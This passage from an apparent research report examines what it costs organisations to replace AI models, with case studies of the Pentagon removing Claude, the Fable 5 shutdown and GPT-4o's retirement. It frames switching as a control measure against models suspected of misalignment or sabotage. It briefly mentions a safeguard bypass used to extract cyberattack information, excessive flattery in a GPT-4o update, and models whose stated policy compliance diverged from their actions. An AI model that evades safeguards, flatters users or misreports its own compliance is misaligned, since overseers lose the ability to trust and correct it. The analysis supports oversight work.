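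*The Handoff Tax* (2026) studies switching models in the middle of long programming tasks. The new model receives a record that contains the old model's guesses and dead ends as well as its useful work. The experiments switch between cheaper and more expensive models of the same family, so they don't cover a move to another developer's model, which is the change that matters most to the objection.

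The old model's history can affect how the new one works. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) examined agents that work over several sessions and pass their history from one session to the next. Strong models generally did worse with a weak model's history than with their own, even when the earlier work was equally correct. Weak models generally did better with a strong model's history. Patterns of reasoning and action carried over from the old model to the new one. An organisation that replaces a suspect agent may therefore have to choose between keeping a history that still shapes the work and discarding information the new agent needs.

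Switching an agent to another model also costs more than the listed prices suggest. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, because they keep intermediate results in a cache. Another model can't use those results. Suppose an agent has a history of 100,000 tokens, and input costs $3 per million tokens when new and $0.30 when cached. Reading the history costs $0.03 if the agent keeps its model and $0.30 if it switches to another with the same prices. *TurnCost* (2026) notes that three routing systems for agents, AgentRouter, SWE-Router and MTRouter, leave this loss out of their calculations, so they may overstate their savings. The extra 27 cents could add up if a router switches models many times a day, but it would hardly matter to a company that is removing a model it suspects of sabotage.

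A gateway changes only the model. In Gibson (2026), *Why the rise of model routing is a bet against permanence*, Neil Dhar of IBM Consulting argues that this gives a company little flexibility if everything around the model is rigid. IBM has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells services to companies that want to become more flexible, but the argument fits the research on agents. Changing everything else can take much more engineering work than changing the model in the gateway.

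### Whether the router becomes indispensable

A company that sends all its requests through one gateway may have exchanged dependence on a model for dependence on the gateway. Investors evidently think that position is valuable. The payments company Stripe (2026) announced on 10 November that it had completed its purchase of the model router OpenRouter, which it had agreed to buy in August. Stripe did not disclose the price when it announced the deal, but *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites reports of $7.5 billion in the New York Times and more than $8 billion in Axios. Only months earlier, investors had reportedly valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026).

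A router can sell for a high price even if its customers are able to leave. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* that routing could itself become a commodity. Mills reports that Meta is working on a competitor, and companies can run open-source gateways on their own computers. Because gateways use similar formats, switching may take little more than a new address and key. Some customers would also have to rebuild their spending rules or open accounts with model providers they had only used through the gateway. Customers would lose little by giving up the router's choice of models, since the best router in *LLMRouterBench* was only four points better than the best single model.

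The company that runs a router can also influence which models get work. OpenRouter has promised to choose models based only on what is best for the user, regardless of its new owner's interests. Customers can partly protect themselves by naming the model they want.

Security is a more serious problem, because a gateway may hold an organisation's keys to all its model providers. Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, twice in 2026. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions that searched users' computers for passwords and keys were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March on the Python Package Index, a public software library. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were unaffected because it used specific, unchanging versions of its components. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across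 2,500 Organizations*, reports that malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

The second attack came on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. The key belonged to an internal tool for running AI agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that LiteLLM removed the published file but didn't cancel the key, which an attacker later used to gain control of LiteLLM's code. The malicious version stayed on the Python Package Index for about two hours, and the security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Within four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of late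 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

LiteLLM released a clean version within a week of the March attack, so neither the company nor its customers were stuck with a compromised gateway. But if an organisation has to shut down its gateway, it loses access to its main model and its backups at once, even though the models still work. To keep a backup that doesn't depend on the gateway, it needs an account with a second provider, a key stored outside the gateway and an application that can connect to that provider directly.

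## What it costs one organisation to change models

A gateway can send an organisation's requests to a different model within seconds. But the application that makes those requests usually contains instructions, software and stored data that engineers have adapted to the old model, and much of the cost of switching comes from adapting them to the new one.

### How long companies say it takes

VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked about this in an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past year while keeping the application around it. A production system is one that customers or employees already depend on. The respondents whose companies had made such a change gave these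 answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The change took a few weeks or more of extra engineering work | 70% |
| It took more than a month | 36% |
| It took almost no extra work | 13% |
| The new model performed as well as the old one or better | 55% |
| Performance dropped and the company reworked the application, or the company went back to the old model | 45% |

The last row combines two outcomes that are very different for safety, and the published figures don't separate them. Companies that reworked their application may have ended up with a usable substitute, but those that went back to their old model did not. Going back would make no sense if a company had removed the model because it was dangerous.

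VentureBeat also didn't ask why companies changed models, which parts they reworked or whether they used a gateway. Upgrading to a newer version from the same developer would presumably count as a replacement, and is probably easier than switching to a rival's model. The companies that had not replaced a model may include those that would find it hardest to do so.

Companies that haven't tried to switch may underestimate the work. Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications, found that 89% of the business leaders it surveyed believed they could change AI vendors within four weeks, and 41% expected it to take two to five working days. Among those who had attempted a migration, only 42% described it as smooth. The other 58% said it had failed or had taken much more effort than expected. Zapier advertises its product as a solution to this problem, so it benefits from results that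 make switching look hard. Changing vendors can also involve more than changing a model. Even so, the results suggest that switching more often requires weeks of work than a change of settings.

### Prompts

A prompt is the text an application sends to a model to explain the task and the format of the answer. Any language model can process a prompt written for another. However, engineers usually refine a prompt by trial and error until one particular model stops making mistakes, so the final wording may depend on how that model tends to respond.

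*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how changing models affected Tursio, a company whose software turns questions in ordinary language into database queries. Tursio's prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, the model it had written them for. The same prompts passed 98% of the tests with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. Both newer models misread a column named TIMES_LATE as a measure of time. GPT-4.1 also followed instructions more literally and inferred less about what the user wanted, so it left out steps that the old prompts didn't state. Tursio's engineers rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, after which GPT-4.1 passed every test.

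A 2% failure rate can be serious because a faulty database query can return a wrong number that looks right. All three models came from OpenAI, so Tursio's experience doesn't show what switching to another developer's models would involve.

In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) studied moves between models from several developers, using the models to extract facts such as colour or screen size from product listings. The part of a prompt that explained the task carried over reliably, but the parts that set the answer's format or followed one provider's conventions often did not. Reusing those parts could produce output that other software could not read. Adapting a prompt by hand took about 60 person-days per model. An automated method needed two days of human effort, finished within one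 to six days and produced prompts about as good.

This work improved the results only slightly. Models given the old prompt word for word scored between 0.5 and 1.5 points lower, out of 100, than they did with an automatically adapted text prompt. This suggests that an organisation in a hurry could often copy its prompts across, accept slightly worse answers and adapt the prompts later. It would first have to check that its other software could still read the output. The adapted prompts also roughly tripled the cost of each request to the two Claude models.

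Prompts that software has optimised for one model are less predictable when used with another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that such prompts lowered other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4% on a test of whether one statement follows from another, but changed about a tenth of the individual answers. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt optimised for Jev 1.13 improved all seven other models' performance on chess puzzles. The prompt optimised for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gave its own model the largest gain of any, but made five of the seven others worse.

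*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses, but it compares a reused prompt with one optimised for the new model, so it measures how much an organisation could gain by re-optimising its prompts. When a model is withdrawn for safety reasons, the more urgent question is whether the old prompt works well enough on the new model to keep the service running, and the evidence suggests that it often does.

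### The harness and its tools

The organisation may also need to change the harness, the code around the model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and that a new one "just maybe acts differently". He thinks the choice of harness now affects results more than the choice among frontier models. Marshall reports that Box therefore tests models and harnesses together.

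Experiments have had mixed results on how well a harness built for one model works with another. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes software that automatically builds harnesses for security work. The harness it built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2 percentage points. The same harness raised the success rate of Gemma-4-31B by 24.5 points, although a harness built for Gemma raised it by 32.2.

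Two other studies found only improvements. *Harness^2* (2026) tested a harness refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash, unchanged, on three other models. On programming tasks, GLM-5 gained 17.3 points, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 2.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 0.3. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that a harness developed with GPT-5.4 helped in all five alternative set-ups, some using other models and some using GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning.

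The results are compatible if a harness contains both general procedures, which help most models, and corrections for one model's mistakes, which may hinder another. An organisation can't tell in advance which effect will be larger, so it has to test its own harness with the substitute. If the harness lowers performance, rebuilding it can be quick. The software in *Reinforcement Building* needed only a few hundred practice attempts per model.

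Tool definitions carry over well when an organisation runs its own harness and connects its tools through the shared standard, MCP. But an organisation that uses a developer's own agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI Codex, may have to replace the harness along with the model. Taboga lists the work involved, which includes setting up credentials and access policies again and reconnecting the agent to the systems that test and release the organisation's software. Security staff may have to approve each permission, so this work can take longer than the programming.

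### Fine-tuning

Some companies fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning changes only that model's parameters, so a company that switches to another model has to repeat the training. It can reuse the examples if it has kept them.

PayPal has experienced this with an agent that helps shoppers research and buy products. According to Marshall, PayPal moved the agent to a smaller, faster model during internal testing, and fine-tuning that model improved its accuracy, but not enough. Ren Zhang, who leads AI products there, said that fine-tuning takes a specialist team and that "when there's a new model, you have to now fine-tune again". PayPal now fine-tunes less. Other companies that do the same will find their models easier to replace, though they may give up some accuracy or speed in the meantime.

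Fine-tuning can also tie a model to a harness. *DCAS* (2026) tested four open-weight programming models that their makers had fine-tuned largely on records from one harness, OpenHands. All four did worse in at least one unfamiliar harness. One solved 49.7% of problems in OpenHands but only 20.4% in another harness. Conflicting limits on text length made two of the models fail completely in Claude Code until the researchers found a workaround. The models had varied less between harnesses before this fine-tuning. A company that picks a substitute by its published score may therefore find that it does much worse in the company's own harness.

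### Stored memory

Many applications keep a record of past work outside the model, so that an agent can look up last month's decisions or a customer's preferences. The organisation keeps this record when it changes models, but the new model may use it less effectively than the old one did.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well one model can use another's notes. They used two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions about each. In one condition, a model condensed each history into notes, and then either the same model or the other one answered from them. Qwen answered 47% of the questions correctly from its own notes, but only 34% from Llama's. Llama did better with Qwen's notes (48%) than with its own (38%). Most errors arose because the notes left out facts, and Llama's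 left out more. A company that changes models may therefore lose or gain by keeping the old model's notes, depending on how good they are.

When the models instead filled in records with a fixed structure, such as a project's name followed by its deadline, accuracy barely depended on which model had written them. Goyal and Ray designed this structure for the information in their test, but real work may include facts that no field covers.

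Some applications search stored text using an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. An organisation that replaces only the main model can keep its search index. If it also changes the embedding model, it has to process every passage again, because the old and new numbers don't match. In one test, rebuilding the whole index raised accuracy by 11.9 points, while rebuilding half of it raised accuracy by only 5 points. The half-rebuilt index produced no error message, so engineers might not notice the problem.

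Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the notes after a change of model. Rewriting the old notes never brought the new model to 90% of the accuracy it achieved with its own notes. Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases when it worked from the original histories instead, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama never did, because it hit its output length limit before finishing. The models were small and the histories short, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier models, but no model can recover a fact from notes that omit it.

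The original records are especially valuable when an organisation removes a model for safety reasons, because it then has reason to distrust the notes the model wrote. But keeping complete histories creates privacy and security risks, so Goyal and Ray recommend encrypting them, limiting access and setting a date to delete them.

### Cached context

A company that changes provider loses the discount on cached text, so it pays the full price the first time it sends the new provider a long history. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* by sending the same histories to DeepSeek's deepseek-flash, which had already cached them, and to qwen3.8-flash, which had not.

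For a history of 10,000 tokens, the new provider's charge was about 13 times what it cost to stay. It was 25 times as much at 100,000 tokens and 26 times as much at 200,000. The researchers traced the gap at 100,000 tokens to two causes:

1. Qwen's full price per token was about 20 times DeepSeek's price for cached tokens.
2. Qwen divided the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens.

Together these would make switching about 28 times as expensive as staying. The measured ratio was lower because DeepSeek also charged full price for the new question and the answer, which raised the cost of staying.

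Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to the value of DeepSeek's cache, because the gap disappears when neither provider has a cache. In that case, Qwen charged 44% to 47% less than DeepSeek for the same history. A customer who stayed with DeepSeek would also pay full price whenever the cache expired. The experiment covers only two providers, and other pairs would give different ratios.

The dollar amounts also look less alarming than the ratios. At Qwen's listed price, sending 200,000 tokens of history costs two or three cents, so moving 100,000 such histories would cost about $3,000. At Anthropic's price of $8 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, the same move would cost about $160,000, but few applications have that many histories longer than a typical novel. The new provider can cache each history after receiving it once, so the extra charge is largely a one-time cost.

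In this experiment, the delay was a bigger problem than the expense, because a customer in a live conversation would notice it. With 200,000 tokens of history, DeepSeek began its answer after 1.5 seconds, while Qwen took 71 seconds without a cache and 41 seconds with one.

### Tests and staff experience

An organisation can usually reuse its tests when it changes models, because a question with a known answer can be put to any model. Tursio built a set of 110 questions from its customers' real work for future migrations. Its engineers run the questions on a new model, rewrite the prompts that fail and repeat until every question passes. They still have to check by hand that the questions make sense. Some tests are harder to reuse because, as Taboga notes, companies may tune them to one model's behaviour. A test that expects the old model's exact wording could reject a good answer from the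 new one.

Agents that have to obey rules need to be tested on their actions as well as their answers. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open-weight models the same role description, the same rules and the same memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. They first asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a decision in one of 12 regulated fields and pushed back on its choice, for example by having a manager press for an exception.

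Every model said it would comply fully with policy, but their decisions differed. Over 5,760 runs, switching models significantly changed how often the agent followed the rules in some cases and made no measurable difference in others. The shared role description and memories greatly improved compliance in one model and had little effect on the other two. An organisation that only asked the candidate models whether they would comply would have judged them all equally reliable.

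The people who work with a model also learn what it is good at, where it fails and how to phrase requests. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes this knowledge in a mathematical model of competition between developers. In it, a company's experience with one model family makes that family cheaper to adapt, which gives the company a reason to stay. If the company can also apply that experience to a rival's model, the original developer finds it harder to keep the customer. The analysis shows how such experience could keep customers from switching, but not how much it is worth.

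Individual users face a similar loss because their chat histories, and the personal settings built on them, don't easily move between providers. In its account of its survey, Zapier adds that workflows collect small adaptations that nobody documents because they were supposed to be temporary. Engineers may discover these only when the new model fails without them.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to process claims, and the system is worth $200,000 a week (an invented figure). The insurer begins to suspect that the model is misaligned and switches it off the same day.

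Six engineers need six weeks to fit another model to the application, which costs $180,000 at $5,000 per engineer per week. During those weeks, staff and a hastily connected substitute manage half of the work, so the insurer loses $600,000 of value. The new model then does the job 5% less well for a year, which costs another $520,000. Removing the model therefore costs $1.3 million in total. With no substitute, losing the system for a year would cost $10.4 million.

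| Situation | Engineering | Value lost during the change | A year of slightly worse work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer removes the model at once | $180,000 | $600,000 | $520,000 | $1.3 million |
| The old model runs until the new one is ready | $180,000 | $0 | $520,000 | $700,000 |
| The insurer removes the model at once, but has rehearsed and needs one week | $30,000 | $100,000 | $520,000 | $650,000 |
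| There is no substitute | | | | $10.4 million |

With the substitute, the insurer needs much less suspicion to justify removing a model. If a misaligned model would cause $20 million of damage, removing it at once is worthwhile when the insurer puts the chance of misalignment above 6.5%. Without a substitute, the chance would have to be above 52%.

The second row describes an ordinary migration. Engineers can test the new model while the old one keeps running, and go back to the old one if the new one performs poorly. Tursio had this advantage. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4-32k a year before shutting it down, and gave three months' notice for GPT-4.5-preview. Most of the companies in VentureBeat's survey probably had a similar overlap, since they could go back to their old models. Their answers cover engineering work, which is a minor part of the cost when a company has to remove a model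 immediately.

An insurer that suspects sabotage may be unable to keep the old model running for six weeks. Keeping it running would save $600,000, but that is worthwhile only if the model is likely to do less than that amount of harm in that time. The insurer might reduce the danger by restricting the model to work that people check, but it would also lose some of the model's value.

Rehearsal can largely make up for the missing overlap. In the third row, the insurer has already adapted its prompts and harness to a second model, so it can act immediately for slightly less than the cost of an ordinary migration. The insurer has to pay for the rehearsals and repeat them as its application changes. For a system this valuable, it could spend several hundred thousand dollars on them and still save money overall if it ever had to remove the model, but it would not recover that money if the suspicion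 never arose.

### Whether switching is getting easier

Several developments are lowering the cost of changing models. Shared formats and MCP have reduced the programming needed to connect a new model. Automated methods can adapt prompts in days. *Don't Start Over* (2026) describes moving personalised prompts through a chain of five models without retraining on users' data, with only a minor loss at one step. The Amazon researchers found that stronger models gained less from adapted prompts, so prompts may become less of an obstacle as models improve.

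Users can also take some of their data with them. Anthropic lets people import memories into Claude and export them, though Goyal and Ray's results suggest that how well imported notes work depends on who wrote them. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to make it easier for customers to switch to a competitor. Such rules can help an organisation recover its records, but it would still have to adapt its prompts and repeat any fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues propose that a new provider should charge less for the older parts of a transferred history. They calculate that this would save 4% to 68% on a history of ten exchanges, depending on how steeply the discount rises with age. No provider offers such a discount, and it would reduce only one of the smaller costs of switching.

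Customers move quickly where they can. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) cites figures from Vercel, which sells a gateway, that put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks. Much of that movement may be new work, and people who use a gateway have already made switching easier. Taboga gives a clearer example of a customer moving existing work, in which the start-up Lindy reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

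Agents make changing models more difficult. Moving a program that summarises documents to another model takes little more than a prompt and a set of tests. An agent that has managed a company's purchasing for a year may have thousands of notes and access to dozens of systems, and staff may have learned to work around its mistakes. Each month of use adds to what the company would have to move or rebuild, and the provider has a commercial interest in making that harder.

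No one seems to have followed the same applications for long enough to measure which effect is stronger. In VentureBeat's survey, the share of companies that had to rework their application or go back to the old model was 45%, with no significant change between September and October, but a month is too short to show a trend. Simple, well-tested applications will most likely become cheaper to move to a new model, while long-running agents become more expensive to move. Companies are giving agents more of their important work, so the average cost of switching could fall even as the systems that matter most for safety become harder to replace.

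## What happened when models were withdrawn

Several times since 2023, a government or a developer has taken an AI model away from people who were using it. These withdrawals show more directly than surveys whether moving work to another model is cheap and quick, because the users did not choose the timing and few had prepared.

### The order to remove Claude

Anthropic's Claude reached the US military's classified networks in late 2024. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, it was the only large language model publicly known to operate there until early 2026. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the US military used Claude more widely than any other AI system. Claude was also part of Maven, a platform from the defence software company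 Palantir. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) describes Maven as the Pentagon's flagship AI programme, which gathers data from many sources to speed up intelligence analysis and targeting decisions.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials knew before the break that they could not just switch Claude off. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes one who was considering an end to the partnership in mid-February, but who said this would require "an orderly replacement". Events then went as follows:

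- **27 February:** President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that he set a period of six months for Anthropic to hand its services over to another provider.
- **3 March:** Hegseth made the designation, which normally applies to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon announced two days later that it had formally notified Anthropic, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports.
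- **17 March:** Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
- **Early June:** The Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) describes.
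- **10 September:** Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work had moved.
- **October:** The Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude.

The Pentagon had a willing replacement for Claude within hours of the blacklisting, when OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks. The Pentagon still needed more than seven months to remove Claude.

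### Why it took months

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing another model was simple, and the magazine put the time at minutes. Replacing what people had built around Claude was slower. Soon after the designation, Air Force Times carried interviews with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors. Two of them said that Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some staff went back to Microsoft Excel for searches that Claude had been doing.

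The Pentagon also had to find out where Claude was in use, so it ordered its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products. A private company with one gateway could get much of this information from its records.

The next step was security approval, and one contractor expected recertifying systems for military use to take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months. These delays come from the Pentagon's rules and would apply to almost any new software. Companies without such rules could start sooner, though starting is much easier than finishing. Capital Brief reports that ten defence start-ups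 began replacing Claude within days.

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were using Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Others prepared to return to Claude as soon as the dispute ended. Many of these people thought Claude was the best model available, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

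The bet on a reversal was reasonable. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic during the summer, which left the designation in doubt until the appeal was decided. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported a ruling for the government on 25 September. That ruling may not be final, because 17 former officials have filed a brief asking the court to hear the case again, according to Vincent (2026) at the defence news site DefenseScoop. A safety recall could face the same difficulty, since the provider can sue and users who expect it to win have a good reason to put off switching.

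Staff also had to learn how the new models fail. People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers needed checking. Lauren Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. An organisation can reduce this problem by letting staff practise with a second model beforehand, but installing the new model faster won't prevent it.

### Conflicting accounts of Maven

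*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". But BBC sources said Claude was still in Maven shortly before the Pentagon's announcement in October. Both could be right if Palantir had moved most of Maven's work to other models but left Claude running in some part of it. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace the model in a targeting platform during wartime if the BBC's sources are right, or a few months if Michael is.

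On either account, the Pentagon moved faster than Saunders had predicted. It still missed its own deadline, which fell in early September, six months after the designation. If Michael was right that only about a tenth of the work remained, it missed narrowly. Pressure from the top probably sped up the work. One official told Air Force Times that staff were obeying because nobody wanted to end their career over the issue.

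Michael also said that the people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He is not a neutral witness, because he led the negotiations with Anthropic and had attacked the company in public. His comparison may also be unfair to Claude if users were judging a new ChatGPT against the Claude they had used months earlier. No one has published a test of the models on Maven's work, but his account makes it less likely that the replacements were much worse, and none of these reports describes an interruption to Maven. Any lasting shortfall may therefore have been small, and the replacements may even have been better.

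Another official complained to Vincent about spending four hours on government systems on work that took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official blamed the lack of connections in GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal. Staff there could not build agents or link the models to their email, and a better model would not have changed that.

Michael admitted that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of who was right in the dispute. He was thinking of performance, since troops would have been stuck with that model if it had fallen behind its rivals. A safety planner would choose the same remedy, which is to use several models, and the Pentagon has begun to do so. On 31 August it added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already had Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). However, staff may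 not have tested any two of the three on the same job.

The Pentagon's experience is weak evidence of what would happen in an emergency, because Claude kept running while its replacements were prepared. According to Air Force Times, the military continued to use Claude in the conflict with Iran after the Pentagon had blacklisted it as a risk to national security. Pentagon officials had fallen out with Anthropic over contract terms and presumably did not expect Claude to sabotage anything. If they had expected sabotage, they would have had to either keep a model they distrusted in a targeting system or do without it in the middle of a war, and nobody knows how much doing without it would have harmed operations.

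Claude was also easier to remove than a more independent system would have been. Lauren Kahn described its role as closer to a chatbot than to an autonomous agent. It sat on top of existing software, which could keep working without it, and had no connection to weapons.

### The overnight shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with the more powerful Mythos 5, but had safeguards to stop people from using it to hack. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, researchers at Amazon still got it to provide information about carrying out a cyberattack. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model.

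Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn had reported the shutdown by 12:25 the next morning in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

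The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and customers could use Fable 5 again on 1 July (see also Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Most users had gone without it for 19 days. The new version of Fable 5 passed some security questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and some users complained that it had become worse at programming and refused basic questions about biology.

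This shutdown shows that a developer can withdraw a closed model worldwide in an evening, even against its own wishes. Anthropic could do this because the model ran only on computers that it or its partners controlled. No one could do the same to an open-weight model, since anyone who had downloaded it could keep running it.

The effect on customers is harder to establish. The Next Web reports that developers who had been evaluating Fable 5 went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to earlier Opus models, and calls the downgrade significant for programming-heavy work. The shutdown also stopped a software project that Fable 5 had been handling well for a writer at the technology site ServeTheHome, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate on the same task. After only three days, at least one user had work for which Fable 5 had no good substitute, though the writer lost only a few days' progress.

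Some people moved to open-weight models. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reports that MiniMax M3, from a Chinese developer, became the third most popular model among users of Kilo's programming tool on OpenRouter after news of the shutdown. The size of the move is unclear because Kilo, which sells access to M3, gives no earlier ranking.

Spending records suggest that most of Anthropic's customers could manage without Fable 5. The programmer Simon Willison cites July figures from Ramp, which provides credit cards to 70,000 businesses. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of these businesses' spending on Anthropic's models and Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3%, both more than Fable 5, although Fable 5 was available all month. Willison thinks its high price put people off. But *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because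 of the government's decision, before recovering.

The loss was small mainly because customers had had so little time to become dependent on Fable 5. Subscribers were still in a promotional period when it cost nothing extra, and companies were still deciding whether to build on it. Anyone who lost it could return to the model they had used the week before, with the prompts and tools they had written for that model. Customers who had relied on a model for a year would not have such a recent setup to return to.

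For many customers, the nearest replacement was another Claude model. That was good enough when the concern was one way around Fable 5's safeguards. If the government had distrusted Claude models in general, those customers would have had to switch to other companies, which would have needed enough spare computing capacity to serve them.

The government acted on evidence that Anthropic considered very weak. The company said it had received only a verbal account of a narrow technique, which consisted largely of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws, and it disagreed that this evidence justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The case roughly fits the objection's prediction that people act on less evidence when replacement is easy. But it is weak support, because the officials who gave the order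 did not bear most of its consequences and the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic.

### GPT-4o and the people who wanted it back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, so the change affected people who used the app. Switching should have taken them almost no effort, because GPT-5 was already in the app, with the same interface and their old conversations. It also did better on most tests of ability.

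Many users were furious when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Within about a day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would be able to choose the model again, and the company restored it within days. OpenAI later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

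Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected 150 posts that these users wrote in Japanese and English on 8 and 9 August. They often described GPT-4o as a trusted partner, or even as a boyfriend. The Japanese posts mostly expressed loss, while the English ones contained more anger, criticism and jokes. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 social media posts and found that users resisted mainly because they had built GPT-4o into their work or felt a bond with it as a companion. Lai also found that the lack of choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights.

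People who post about losing a model are probably more attached to it than most users, so neither study shows how common such feelings were. Both do show that a replacement can match a model's abilities and still not replace it for some users. Someone who values a particular companion may regard a more capable model as a stranger. For that person, removing the original causes a large and lasting loss that no benchmark would measure.

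Users' attachment to a model matters for safety because the quality they love can be close to the fault that worries developers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model excessively flattering. Naito concluded that when users are strongly attached to a model, even changes made for safety can meet rapid, widespread resistance, which leaves developers less time to correct the model's behaviour.

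In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That was still probably hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure was low partly because people on the free plan could no longer choose the model. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Their protests in August had kept GPT-4o in the app for six months. OpenAI had no urgent reason to remove it then, so nobody knows whether it would have given way if it had believed the model was dangerous.

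### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Researchers have measured the effect on people's work for only one withdrawal, an older one in Italy. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy and restored it on 28 April, after changing its privacy notices and controls. At the time of the block, ChatGPT was four months old and had few comparable rivals.

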